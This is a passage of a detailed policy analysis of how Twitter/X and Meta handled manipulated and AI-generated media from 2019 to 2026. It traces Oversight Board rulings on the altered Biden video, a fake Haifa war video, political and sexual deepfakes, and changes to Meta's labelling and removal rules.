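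Yoel Roth told reporters that Twitter cared about the outcome and not the method, and that it would generally label something like the Pelosi video (Paul, 2020, *Twitter to label deepfakes and other deceptive media*). KPBS (2020) reported that from 5 March users might see a blue exclamation mark and the words "manipulated media" under such posts.

Twitter had consulted the public on a draft and received more than 6,500 responses. Nearly nine in ten respondents found warning labels acceptable, while 55% of the Americans surveyed accepted the removal of all misleading altered media. More than 90% supported removal when the poster clearly intended certain kinds of harm. The respondents were not a random sample, but they favored labels in general and removal for harm, which is close to the arrangement Meta adopted four years later.

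A rule about deception and harm relies heavily on the judgment of whoever applies it. Axios' *Twitter sets high bar for taking down deepfakes* (2020) observed that Twitter's policy covered a wide range of material but set narrow criteria for deletion. It predicted that the policy would not satisfy politicians such as Joe Biden and Pelosi, who had both complained about manipulated videos of themselves.

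Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (April 2023) kept the three questions and extended the rule to genuine media posted with false context. In July 2024 Musk shared a video that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, with the caption "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. The post had 130 million views, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*, and X added no label. X exempted satire that did not cause significant confusion, and the video's maker had disclosed that it was a parody. But Musk's post left out that disclosure, and under the rule, staff were to consider the context in which someone shared a video.

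In 2025 X merged the rule into a broader policy on authenticity. X's *California Terms of Service Report* (2025) maintains that the merger did not remove or change any policy language. The current policy, *Authenticity* (2025), still forbids deceptively altered media that may cause serious harm or widespread confusion, whatever the method. But it no longer contains the explicit exemption for satire, the section on labelling, or the earlier commitment to lean towards removal in borderline cases. The Californian report still lists labels among the general penalties.

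X first required users to disclose AI content in March 2026, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*. The rule covered only videos of armed conflict from users who earn money through the platform. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* reports that the rule came days after the US and Israel began air strikes on Iran, and that the penalty was a temporary loss of income from the platform. By November 2026 X was testing automatic labels that explain how someone used AI in a post, according to Hutchinson's *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026).

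Twitter's 2020 definition of misleading media has changed only modestly through six years of new generators, because it never depended on what the generators could do. The company's willingness to enforce it has changed much more.

### The altered Biden video

In October 2022 President Biden voted in the midterm elections with an adult granddaughter. He placed an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, where she had indicated, and kissed her on the cheek. Someone then edited footage of this to loop the moment of contact, so that Biden seemed to be touching her breast. Copies of the altered video went viral in January 2023.

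That May, a Facebook user posted a seven-second version with a sexual song lyric and a caption calling Biden "a sick pedophile". The post had fewer than 30 views. Another user reported it as hate speech, and Meta's system closed the report without anyone looking at it. The person who reported it appealed, and when a human reviewer left the post up, took the case to the Oversight Board.

The clip met neither of the conditions Facebook had set in 2020, because Biden said nothing in it and its maker had used ordinary editing. Meta's bullying policy did not cover it either, since that policy allows criminal allegations against adults. Fact-checkers had already rated other posts containing the clip, but each rating applied to the whole post, including the caption, so Meta's software did not carry the ratings over to a post with a different caption.

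On 5 February 2024 the Oversight Board agreed that the post broke no rule and upheld Meta's decision to leave it up. Its decision, *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), also called the rule "incoherent". Meta had never specified which harm it was trying to prevent. The Board judges Meta against international human rights law, under which preventing people from being misled is not by itself a sufficient reason to restrict speech, but protecting the right to vote can be.

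The Board rejected each limit on the rule's scope. It saw little sense in covering invented words but not invented actions, and doubted that speech was still the most misleading kind of manipulation, as Meta had held in 2020. Audio can be at least as misleading as video because it gives listeners fewer clues. The experts the Board consulted agreed almost unanimously that the method of alteration should not matter. They broadly agreed that media altered without AI was still more common and not necessarily less misleading. The Board added that nobody could reliably distinguish AI alterations from other kinds at scale.

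The rule was also badly worded. Meta had published it in two places in different words, and one version put the condition about AI under the phrase "mislead an average person to believe". Read literally, that version applied to videos that viewers would wrongly take to be AI-made.

The Board recommended that Meta extend the rule to audio, to content showing people doing things they did not do, and to every method of alteration. It also asked Meta to state the harms the rule was meant to prevent. It left photographs out for the time being, because labelling only some of them could lead people to assume the rest were genuine, which is known as the implied truth effect. The Board advised Meta to label, rather than remove, manipulated media that broke no other rule, and to apply the label to every identical copy without waiting for a fact-checker. Unlike the ruling on the post, these recommendations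 did not bind Meta.

Some members disagreed and wanted the post removed even under the existing rules. They argued that false evidence of a serious crime is defamatory and damages elections, and that gentler measures would not prevent this harm.

### Labels instead of removal

Meta had begun reviewing the rule in spring 2023, before the Board took the case, so the Board's decision was not the only cause of the change. The company consulted more than 120 stakeholders in 34 countries and surveyed over 23,000 people in 13. In Meta's *Altered Video of President Biden*, updated on 5 April 2024, it accepted all three recommendations and described a new arrangement:

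- Meta would put a "Made with AI" label on video, audio and images when it detected industry-standard signals in the file or when the person posting disclosed the use of AI.
- It might add a more prominent label to any digitally created or altered media that posed a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter.
- It would remove manipulated media only if the post broke another rule, such as those on voter interference, harassment or incitement.

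Meta would start labelling in May 2024 and, in July, stop removing videos solely for breaking the 2020 rule. The company wanted to give people time in between to get used to disclosing AI content. The Oversight Board was "pleased" with the labels.

Meta reported that it had implemented the recommendations in full, but only the more prominent label could be applied regardless of how a post was altered. The ordinary "Made with AI" label, which covered far more posts, still depended on the technique. If someone posted the looped Biden clip again, it would not get the ordinary label, because it was made without AI. With 30 views, it would also be unlikely to reach the people who decide on the prominent label.

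Photographers soon found "Made with AI" on genuine photographs that they had slightly corrected with an AI tool. Editing programs such as Photoshop and Lightroom can record the use of such tools in a file's metadata, which Meta's software read. In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info". In September it announced that it would move the label into the post's menu for media edited, rather than generated, with AI. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) describes this as an attempt to make the label less penalising for photographers who had adjusted real pictures.

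The change was fair to photographers, but it relied on the same crude distinction. One AI tool can remove dust from a wedding photograph or insert a weapon into a picture of a protester. Both are edits, so both get the less visible label.

Meta's disclosure rule did not cover still images until 2 December 2026, when the company extended it to realistic ones. Meta will limit the reach of posts without the required disclosure and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule, according to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Dupré, 2026) and *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content* (Bell, 2026).

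### The four dates

AI fakes and ordinary edits reached the public at different times, and Meta adopted rules for them four years apart.

| | AI video of false speech | Misleading video edited without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public release of the capability | Late 2017; FakeApp by mid-January 2018 | Ordinary editing software, long before 2017 |
| First documented misuse | 11 December 2017, in pornographic videos | May 2019, the Pelosi video |
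| Rule that covers it | 6 January 2020 | February to April 2024 |
| Working enforcement | Unknown | May 2024 at the earliest |
| Lag from misuse to rule | About 25 months | Nearly five years |

The first column makes Facebook's response look better than it was, since the misuse reported in December 2017 was sexual and the 2020 rule concerned speech. The May 2019 date is also generous to Facebook, because people had been editing footage misleadingly for much longer. It marks only the point after which Facebook must have known about the problem.

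It is hard to say when enforcement began to work under either the 2020 rule or its 2024 rewrite. Meta described the videos it removed under the old rule only as a "smaller subset" of manipulated media. In the summer of 2024 it put its AI labels on genuine photographs, and Instagram still missed most of the AI images in Indicator's March 2026 test. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports totals of labelled posts, which don't show how many posts should have been labelled but weren't.

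Twitter's rules covered videos like the Pelosi one less than nine months after that video spread, and it began labelling a month later. The same video had spread on Facebook, which had an extra reason to consider it after admitting that its response was slow. It is therefore hard to explain Facebook's delay until 2024 by saying it needed time to learn. Facebook's choice may have reflected its size and its reluctance to judge political speech, but those are reasons to prefer a narrow rule, and they applied just as much in 2024.

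### Whether ending removal was a retreat

Meta defends labels on grounds of free expression, because removing a video suppresses what the poster wanted to say and keeps other people from examining and disputing it. The Oversight Board added that removal can feed suspicion of a cover-up. Meta had already made a practical argument for labels in 2020. In a passage quoted by Hyperallergic's *Critics Say Facebook's Measures to Limit Manipulated Videos Are Insufficient*, Bickert wrote that videos Facebook removed would still be available elsewhere, whereas a label gives people context. Meta can still remove the most harmful fakes under other rules.

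The survey evidence gives less support for labelling over removal than it appears to. Meta reported that 82% of respondents favoured warning labels on AI content that shows people saying things they did not say. Respondents could favour labels and still want the worst examples removed, and the figure doesn't show how many would choose labels over removal.

Those who see the 2024 change as a retreat can point to the videos Meta's rules no longer covered. Before July 2024, Meta could remove a convincing AI video of a candidate confessing to a crime even if it broke no other rule. After that, the video could stay up, and viewers would learn it was fake mostly from a signal in the file or the uploader's own disclosure, which someone trying to deceive them is unlikely to provide. The Oversight Board also cited evidence from Meta that labels lose their effect over time, possibly because people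 see too many of them.

It is less clear how much protection was lost in practice. If only specialists applied the 2020 rule, they probably saw few of the videos it covered, and the rule never covered the edited videos that critics considered the larger problem. The 2024 arrangement was an improvement for those videos, at least on paper, because Meta could now give them a prominent label, whereas before they had been subject only to fact-checking. Meta's April 2024 response also relied on nearly 100 independent fact-checkers to rate false content, but the company weakened that part of the arrangement in January 2025, when it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States.

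The stronger criticism is that Meta stopped removing videos too soon. It did so two months after labelling began, in the same month that it had to rename the label because of complaints about its use on genuine photographs. The case for labels depends on people seeing them on the videos that need them, and the Board had asked for a label on every identical copy. The free-expression argument did not require Meta to move so quickly. Meta could have kept removing convincing AI videos of people saying things they never said until it had measured how many of them its labels reached. Since it considered these videos a small subset, removing them would have restricted little legitimate expression.

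## AI labels on Meta's war and political videos, 2025 to 2026

In July 2024, Meta stopped removing AI videos of invented speech unless they broke another rule, and relied on labels to warn viewers instead. In each of three rulings between November 2025 and September 2026, the Oversight Board found that a misleading video should have had one of the high-risk labels already in Meta's rules, but did not.

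### How a video gets a label

Meta has three labels for manipulated media. Its software automatically adds the ordinary one, "AI Info", to still images when it finds AI metadata in the file. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, a ruling of 10 March 2026 on a fake war video, records that Meta could not yet label video or audio automatically. A video got the label only if the person posting it declared the use of AI or someone escalated it to Meta's Content Policy team.

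A post qualifies for the "High Risk" label if it shows reliable signs of digital creation or alteration and is particularly likely to deceive the public on an important matter. The "High Risk AI" label also requires reliable signs of AI. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply these two labels, so a front-line reviewer who recognises a dangerous fake can at most escalate it. None of the labels reduces a post's distribution. People who try to reshare a labelled post may see a pop-up first, which may deter some of them.

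Meta told the Board that it penalises only repeated failures to disclose AI video or audio, and only in escalated cases, by limiting distribution or temporarily suspending some account features. Its public policy mentioned possible penalties without describing them.

If the person posting a video hides the use of AI, the label depends on escalation, which the Oversight Board found to be infrequent. The Board's *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*, from November 2025, dealt with the same problem. It concerned a manipulated video that a Facebook user shared during a political crisis in the Philippines, after former president Rodrigo Duterte was sent to the International Criminal Court. The Board let the post stay up but found that it needed a high-risk label, and asked Meta to explain its labels publicly. Four months later, the only detailed public description of the labels was still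 in the Board's decisions.

### The Haifa video

On 13 June 2025 Israel launched air strikes on Iranian nuclear and military sites, and Iran responded by firing hundreds of missiles at Israeli cities. Two days later a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted a video of wrecked buildings and smoke, with the date and the words "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". According to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), the 23-second clip was AI-generated. The page had 161,000 followers, and the person who posted the video was in the Philippines.

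Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP had found that a very similar video, which seems to have started on TikTok, was false and AI-generated. Unrealistic white birds flew through the scene, and several Facebook commenters pointed out that the video was made with AI. The post still drew more than 700,000 views.

Such fakes were common during the war. The Oversight Board cites a BBC report that three deceptive AI videos of the conflict had more than 100 million views. Israel's foreign minister shared a video of a strike on Evin Prison in Tehran. A strike on the prison had taken place, but forensic analysts later judged that the video was probably AI-generated. Proof that footage of a real event is fake can lead people to doubt the event itself. The Board was concerned about this wider loss of trust, which lets people dismiss authentic recordings as fabricated, an effect known as the "liar's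 dividend".

Meta had several warnings about the Haifa post. On the day it went up, a misinformation classifier placed it in the queue for outside fact-checkers. The fact-checkers, who routinely receive more posts from Meta than they can review, never got to it. Six users reported the post nine times in all, but Meta's automated systems didn't give any of the reports enough priority to reach a human reviewer. User reports are an imperfect sign that a video is fake, though. The user who later appealed to the Board complained that Meta allowed "terrorism acts" but didn't make clear whether they knew the video was fake.

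Meta had also activated its Crisis Policy Protocol, which allows extra measures in an emergency, for Israel and Iran. It designated the war a "Trending Event" to help fact-checkers find viral falsehoods. But the protocol did not change the automated moderation systems, so they applied the same models and thresholds to the Haifa post as in peacetime.

Meta's policy staff examined the video only after the Board selected the case on 18 November 2025. They decided it could stay up. Under the Misinformation standard, Meta removes false claims likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, and none of the outside experts it relies on had flagged the video or any related rumour. The staff also decided not to label the video, because too much time had passed for a label to be relevant or urgent.

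The Board agreed that Meta did not have to remove the video. It had probably added to the distress of people it deceived, but nothing indicated that it would lead to violence. The Board objected to how Meta had reached that conclusion, because the company had not assessed the risk itself. Meta had relied on the absence of warnings from its Trusted Partners, outside organisations that alert it to dangerous content. Many of these partners had told the Board that Meta was becoming less responsive to their warnings.

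The Board overturned Meta's decision on the label. Meta's argument about elapsed time has some merit, because a label added in November could help few of the people who saw the video in June. But Meta caused most of the delay. The ceasefire came nine days after the post, so a company that takes months to review wartime videos could use the same argument to avoid labelling almost any of them. The Board's search also found versions of the video still circulating on Meta's platforms weeks later, none of them labelled.

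The post eventually came down for reasons unrelated to AI. The Board noticed signs of deception around the page and asked Meta who was running it. Meta investigated and permanently disabled three administrators' accounts: one for misrepresenting its owner's identity, one because its owner also owned an account that Meta had already disabled, and one for artificially boosting engagement. This removed the page, which had been eligible to earn money through a Meta programme called Stars. The Board argued that accurate enforcement of these rules on behaviour could have prevented the harm. Meta can apply them without establishing how a video was made.

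### What was missing in the Haifa case

| | The Haifa video |
|---|---|
| Public release of the capability | Before June 2025; the Board's decision does not name the generator |
| First documented misuse | 15 June 2025 for this video, though AI fakes had circulated in earlier conflicts |
| Rule that covers it | April 2024, with labels from May 2024 |
| Working enforcement | Not by 10 March 2026, 268 days after the post |

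Meta already had a rule that provided for the label the Board ordered about fourteen months before the video appeared, so a missing rule explains very little of the lag. Some Board members did think the phrase "imminent physical harm" left out slower damage, such as the loss of credible information that people need to hold governments to account. They also wanted Meta to demote fakes with high-risk labels or stop recommending them.

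Meta lacked some of the tools needed to detect AI video. It could not read provenance metadata in video, though the Haifa file may not have carried any. Its classifier had flagged the post as possible misinformation on the first day, but did not establish that AI had made it. Matching a wider range of copies, which does not require software that can recognise AI, might also have caught the post. Meta extends a fact-checker's rating only to identical and nearly identical posts, and the text laid over the Haifa video may have been enough to exclude it, much as a new caption had let the altered Biden clip escape earlier ratings.

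No Meta employee, contractor or fact-checker looked at the post during the war, although the high-risk labels require human review. A reviewer who read the comments or looked up AFP's findings would have had good reason to escalate the post.

More reviewers would not have been enough, however, because when the specialists finally saw the video, they decided a label was not worthwhile.

### A rule that reviewers could not enforce

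The Oversight Board found in June 2025 that ordinary reviewers were also not "empowered" to enforce Meta's ban on celebrity fraud. The case concerned a gambling app's advertisement that used a deepfake of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário. *The Oversight Board says Meta has an AI deepfake problem* reports that the advertisement was viewed more than 600,000 times and reported more than 50 times, and that Meta left it up. The Board concluded that the company was probably letting through significant amounts of scam content.

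Some caution is reasonable, because a reviewer can't easily find out whether a footballer has agreed to promote an app, and a wrong guess would remove a legitimate advertisement. But Meta left the whole decision to specialists, so reviewers could not act even on obvious fakes. The indicators of fakery that the Board told Meta to give reviewers would have let them act on the clearer cases without checking every contract.

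According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough*, a Meta spokesperson called many of the Board's claims "simply inaccurate" and said the company was enforcing aggressively against scams and testing facial recognition technology. Facial recognition could help with fakes of celebrities, but it would not have helped with a video of collapsing buildings.

### The Board's recommendations and Meta's reply

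The Board attached seven recommendations to the Haifa ruling, each with a test of whether Meta had carried it out. Meta replied on 8 May 2026. Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, reviewed the answers in a blog post, *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.

| The Board's recommendation | Its test | Meta's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Create a Community Standard for AI-generated content, separate from the one on misinformation | Meta publishes the standard | Declined |
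| Stop depending on outside partners' signals to find misinformation that risks imminent harm in a crisis | Meta amends the Misinformation standard | Already part of its work |
| Show users Content Credentials wherever they are available | Meta reports on the changes to its products | Partly implemented |
| Invest in stronger detection tools for audio, video and images | Meta adopts them and shares performance data by language and country | Partly implemented |
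| Attach provenance information and invisible watermarks to everything Meta AI makes | Meta reports how consistently it does so | Partly implemented |
| Apply the high-risk labels much more often, with better escalation from software and ordinary reviewers | Meta opens new escalation routes and gives quarterly totals for 2026 | Assessing feasibility |
| Explain the penalties for failing to disclose AI content | Meta publishes the criteria, the features it limits and for how long | Assessing feasibility |

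In response to the recommendation on outside partners, Meta pointed to its existing crisis procedures. Before critical events, it works with outside and in-house experts to prepare "Pre-Reviewed Harmful Claims", which help it enforce its misinformation and harm policy at scale. Mansour considered this a partial step at best, because Meta also needs to respond quickly to crises it has not predicted. Even a complete list of claims could have left the Haifa video without a label, because the claims support a policy on physical harm, and both Meta and the Board thought the video fell below that policy's threshold for removal.

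The three partly implemented recommendations concern technology that should make more labels automatic. One of them asks Meta to attach Content Credentials consistently to output from its own AI tools. The Oversight Board was troubled by reports that Meta did not do so, even though it sits on C2PA's steering committee. A company that makes both the generator and the platform can add a signal to the content it generates and look for that signal in what people post. But this would still miss fakes from generators that add no signal, so it doesn't replace review.

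The recommendation on escalation routes was the most relevant to what went wrong in the Haifa case, but Meta agreed only to assess it. The Board had asked Meta for quarterly totals of high-risk labels, even if it could not say how many other posts it had left unlabelled. The totals would not show what share of dangerous fakes Meta was catching, but they would show whether it was using the labels more often.

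By Mansour's count, Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations in full or in part since the Board's first decision in 2021, but Mansour thought partial measures were not good enough here. A few earlier recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years.

### Whether AI content needs its own standard

The only recommendation Meta rejected outright was to write a separate standard, a decision Mansour called a missed opportunity for "structural clarity". The Oversight Board argued that the Misinformation standard is the wrong place for rules on labels, disclosure and provenance. Those rules also apply to AI content that deceives nobody, so placing them there could confuse people about their purpose. Someone with an innocent AI video should be able to find out what to declare without reading a policy on dangerous rumours. The Board also thought a clearer standard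 could improve users' behaviour.

One argument against a separate standard is the Board's own 2024 ruling on the altered Biden video, in which it told Meta that the method of alteration should not matter. The "High Risk" label follows that principle, since it also covers edits made without AI. A standard for AI content alone would have to leave such edits out or repeat the rules on them elsewhere. Two sets of rules could also make it harder to decide which applies to a video that combines real footage with AI sound.

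The separate standard also looks less urgent than the proposals on review and escalation. The existing rules covered the Haifa video, and moving them into a separate standard would not have gotten the video reviewed. Meta could provide most of the clarity the Board wanted by publishing its criteria for the three labels and its penalties for non-disclosure. The Board asked for the criteria in the Duterte case and again in March.

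### The Scottish councillor

The ruling of 17 September 2026 dealt with the same labels, this time for a deepfake of a local politician. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an album with a short, apparently AI-generated video in which a Labour Party councillor in Scotland appears to welcome refugees "even if they rape our women". The album's caption accused her of tax evasion without evidence, according to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026). The album also had an apparently genuine photograph of the councillor with other women at a protest against the far right, and named them.

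The album and video had more than 5,000 views, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026). The councillor and one other person reported the video for bullying and harassment, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review. Both appealed, and Meta kept the post up, again without human review. The other person then took the case to the Board. The councillor told the Board that the invented words ran "contrary to everything" she stood for, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026). She had also reported the video to law enforcement.

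After the Board raised the case, Meta found no violation. Its ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" protects private adults but not adult public figures. The company also interpreted the invented sentence as being about some refugees, while its Hateful Conduct policy forbids equating all or most refugees with criminals.

A majority of the Oversight Board disagreed with that reading and ordered Meta to remove the video because it thought the sentence accused refugees as a group of serious crime and predatory sexual behaviour. A minority thought that the video attacked the councillor's supposed opinions rather than refugees, and that the threshold for removing political speech should be higher. The minority was probably right about the main target, but the attack works only if viewers connect refugees with rape, and the sentence doesn't limit that connection to a few people.

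The ruling gives politicians little protection from other deepfakes. Meta had to remove this one because of what it implied about refugees, and the Board agreed that the councillor, as a public figure, could not rely on the bullying rules. A video in which she falsely confessed to stealing public money might have stayed up with a label.

The Board therefore also considered how Meta should have treated the video if it had not been hate speech, and its members split three ways. The majority wanted a "High Risk AI" label. One minority considered that too restrictive and preferred the ordinary "AI Info" label. The other minority would have removed the video because the harm was grave and Meta does not in practice apply many AI labels. This last argument weakens Meta's defence of labels, which is that they inform viewers without suppressing speech. If Meta seldom applies a label, it does not inform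 viewers, and the person in the video has no remedy.

Meta had decided against any AI label, partly because the video seemed meant to be funny. Bot Mutiny says Meta also thought a high-risk label unnecessary because no election or crisis was imminent and few people had engaged with the post. The majority found Meta's points about timing and reach "unconvincing". An audience of 5,000 is small for Facebook but could include many of the people who vote for one councillor.

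Meta had cited comedy before as a reason not to label an AI video. In April 2026 the Oversight Board took up an eight-second AI video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar, who appeared to rage about automated campaign calls. According to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026), the company decided against a label because the video seemed comic and so was unlikely to pose a particularly high risk of deception. In a public comment on the case, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (2026) argued that this threshold was too high and called for a label wherever there was a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public.

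Meta requires people to declare photorealistic AI video even when it is a joke. Comic intent may therefore be a reason to withhold a high-risk label, but it doesn't explain why the councillor's video lacked the ordinary "AI Info" label. That label would have appeared if the person who posted the video had declared it, without anyone having to judge the humour. Meta confirmed that it did not penalise the user for failing to disclose.

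### The female campaigner and Meta's response

The Board's second deepfake ruling that day exposed a gap in a rule. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), a young Muslim woman in Europe gave a news interview as a volunteer for a menstrual health campaign and then faced widespread online abuse about her appearance. Someone used AI to alter the interview so that she appeared to introduce herself as the holder of a new official health post. The video then showed her exercising and giving diet advice while eating junk food.

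The campaigner was not a politician, so Meta's protections for private adults should have been more useful to her. But Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the "unwanted manipulated imagery" rule did not cover invented actions or conduct, and that the post did not directly say she was physically inferior. Meta left the post up. Its 2020 deepfake rule had a similar gap, which the company closed for labels in 2024, but its harassment rules still allowed a fabricated performance in 2026.

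The Board found that the video broke the bullying and harassment policy anyway and ordered Meta to remove it. It also asked Meta to widen the imagery rule to cover deepfakes of private individuals saying or doing things they never said or did. The wider wording would help reviewers who apply the policy without the Board's interpretation.

*Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* (Kitson, 2026) counts twelve recommendations across the two cases, nine of them in the councillor's case. The Board asked Meta to use the "High Risk AI" label more widely, publish more data on its labels and impose tougher penalties on accounts that repeatedly share misleading AI content. It also wanted Meta to put a warning screen in front of some AI content and show posts with high-risk labels lower in users' feeds. Only some members had called for demotion in the Haifa ruling. *Oversight Board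 says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* (Bell, 2026) reports that the Board also wanted Meta to prioritise AI content when users report it, a request that dealt directly with the missing reviews.

Prioritising reports is probably the most useful of these changes, since users had reported both the Haifa video and the councillor's. Meta would have to recognise that a reported video may be AI-made, but a rough guess would be enough because a person would then check it. The warning screen is harder to assess. The Board cited evidence in 2024 that labels lose their effect over time, and people may learn to click through a frequent warning just as quickly.

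Meta promised to carry out the campaigner ruling within seven days and, where it could, to act on identical posts in the same context. It had 60 days, until 16 November, to answer the recommendations, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026).

The disclosure penalties that Meta announced on 2 December partly meet the Board's requests, but Meta still has to find an undeclared video before it can penalise anyone.

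## Sexualised deepfakes and a Meta rule written about "photoshop"

Labels don't help the victims of sexual deepfakes, and Meta's rules have long called for removing such images. But the rule that dealt with them most directly banned "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings", and it still said "photoshop" almost two years after the Oversight Board asked Meta to replace the word. The delay did less harm than might be expected, because Meta's staff applied the rule to AI images anyway. Meta has had more trouble getting a person to review the images and deciding when the woman shown has not consented.

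### What the ban covered

The word "photoshop" comes from an older bullying rule, which appears among the past versions of Meta's *Bullying and Harassment*. Before May 2019, Facebook banned content that someone had "photoshopped to target and demean an individual", but its bullying policy covered only private people. In October 2021, Meta committed in *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* to also removing "severe sexualizing content" about public figures, along with pages and groups dedicated to sexualising them.

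By 2024, Meta's ban on sexualised photoshop protected everyone, famous or not. The internal guidelines applied the ban to images manipulated to sexualise a person in ways the person probably would not want. Their example was a real person's head on a nude or nearly nude body. Reviewers did not need evidence that the person had objected, because Meta presumed that such images were unwanted.

That example describes the face-swapped pornography of 2017. A generator can now produce the whole picture, so there may be no original body to edit. A rule about "photoshop" still covers such a picture if reviewers read the word loosely, but a victim searching for the right rule may not know that.

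### Two public figures, two outcomes

On 25 July 2024 the Oversight Board decided two cases together in *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024). One concerned an Instagram account that shared only AI-made or manipulated images of Indian women, including a nude picture, seen from behind, of a woman who resembled an Indian public figure. The same set included a picture of her in beachwear, which was probably the source. A user reported the nude image as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it automatically, and it closed the user's appeal the same way. Meta removed the image only after the Board took up the case.

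The other image, posted to a Facebook group for AI creations, showed a man groping a nude woman who resembled an American public figure. Meta's software removed it without a report because Meta's specialists had already added an identical image, posted earlier, to a Media Matching Service bank. The bank stores a digital fingerprint of each forbidden image and finds copies by comparing fingerprints.

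Meta had not put the Indian image in the bank. It told the Oversight Board that it had relied on news reports to decide that the American image was spreading, and that there were none about the Indian one. It added the Indian image after the Board asked why it was missing. A private woman would rarely get press coverage, so she would have to find and report each copy herself. The bank would also miss new fakes of her, since each has a different fingerprint.

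Meta concluded that both images broke the photoshop rule, and the Board agreed, so the rule's wording didn't cause the difference between the two cases. But the wording did make the rule hard to find. The RATI Foundation, an Indian organisation that helps victims get AI-made sexual images taken down, told the Board that it had never heard of the ban and had always reported such images under other policies. Placing the rule among the bullying rules also made it harder to find, since many people post these images to gain followers or money and may not intend to bully anyone.

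A rule about manipulated images is also hard to enforce when reviewers cannot tell that an image is manipulated. Meta's nudity policy did not forbid the Indian picture, because it banned only close-ups of bare buttocks. Meta could remove the picture because the account and its hashtags identified it as AI-made. The Board pointed out that a similar image without such clues would have stayed up. Reviewers are more likely to treat a fake as a photograph that its subject was happy to share when it is convincing and its maker discloses little.

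### Meta changes one word and keeps the other

The Board asked Meta to move the ban into the Adult Sexual Exploitation standard, which already covered real intimate images shared without consent. It also recommended replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual" and "photoshop" with a general term for manipulated media, and asked Meta to treat signs that an image was AI-made or manipulated as evidence of a lack of consent.

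Meta agreed to replace "photoshop" but did not expect to move the rule or drop "derogatory", according to Meta's *Explicit AI Images Bundle* (2024). Its argument for keeping "derogatory" is somewhat persuasive. The photoshop rule requires no evidence about consent, and Meta feared that under a rule against "non-consensual" images, reviewers would look for such evidence and remove fewer images. Meta also thought that some sexualised political commentary is degrading without being exploitative, and that the exploitation standard's stricter penalties would be excessive for it. The Board could reply that reviewers would have nothing further to look for if AI manipulation itself counted as evidence of missing consent. Changing "derogatory" to "non-consensual" and counting AI manipulation as evidence therefore make sense only together.

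Meta was slow to make even the change it had accepted. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) introduced the company's latest progress report on 19 March 2026. In that report, almost eighteen months after agreeing to the change, Meta was "still in the process" of updating the wording. It had not finished when the Board returned to the subject in June. Meta has since removed "photoshop" but kept "derogatory", and the standard now bans "derogatory sexualized drawings or digitally created/altered content".

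WITNESS, a human rights organisation that had advised the Board on both occasions, called Meta's answers "documented refusals". That is fair for Meta's answers on "derogatory" and on the move to another standard, but too strong for the rest, because Meta did eventually replace "photoshop", and in October 2025 it revised the exploitation standard to name AI-generated imagery.

### An eight-second video on Instagram

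In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman in a tight dress, who moves and adjusts the dress so that her underwear shows in a few frames. The next day an automated system that looks for harmful posts likely to go viral flagged the video, but Meta did not prioritise it for human review. A few days later two users reported it as pornography and one of them then appealed, but nobody reviewed the reports or the appeal.

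That user then told the Oversight Board that the video was AI-made and impersonated a friend who had not agreed to it. The friend had already closed her account, but the poster kept making sexualised content from her image. According to the Board's decision of 23 June 2026, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, Meta's specialists looked at the post only after the Board raised it. They found no violation and restricted the video to adults.

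By then the exploitation standard covered AI images, so reviewers could apply it without stretching any old wording. Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* sets three conditions for non-consensual intimate imagery, and a post must meet all of them:

- The imagery is non-commercial, and someone produced it in a private setting.
- The person in it is nude or nearly nude, engaged in sexual activity or in a sexually suggestive pose. AI-generated imagery counts.
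- Something indicates that the person did not consent to the sharing.

For the last condition, Meta accepts three kinds of signal. One is a vengeful context, such as a caption or page title that shows an intent to humiliate. Another is an independent source: a police record, a news report of a leak, or a representative of the victim. The third is a report from the person in the image or from someone with the same name.

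Meta conceded more than its conclusion suggests. It told the Board that the woman counted as nearly nude under this rule, because she was wearing lingerie or sleepwear, and that the video would have been a violation had she reported it herself. Without her report, Meta had no indication that she was "a real person". The company also considered its other two rules on sexual content, and the video slipped between all three:

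| Meta's rule | Must something indicate missing consent? | Did Meta count the woman as nearly nude? | Meta's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Yes | Yes, because lingerie or sleepwear counts | No violation, for want of a signal |
| Derogatory sexualised photoshop | No | No, under a narrower definition | No violation |
| Adult nudity | No | No, under the same narrower definition | No violation, but adults only |

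Meta applied its broad definition of near nudity only where it required evidence about consent, and used a narrow one in the rule that presumed an image was unwanted. Meta argues that a broad definition in the nudity rule would catch harmless pictures. That is reasonable for a rule that ignores consent, but less persuasive for the photoshop rule, which applies only to altered images of real people. Meta responds that the two rules deal with different kinds of abuse.

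### When AI itself is evidence of missing consent

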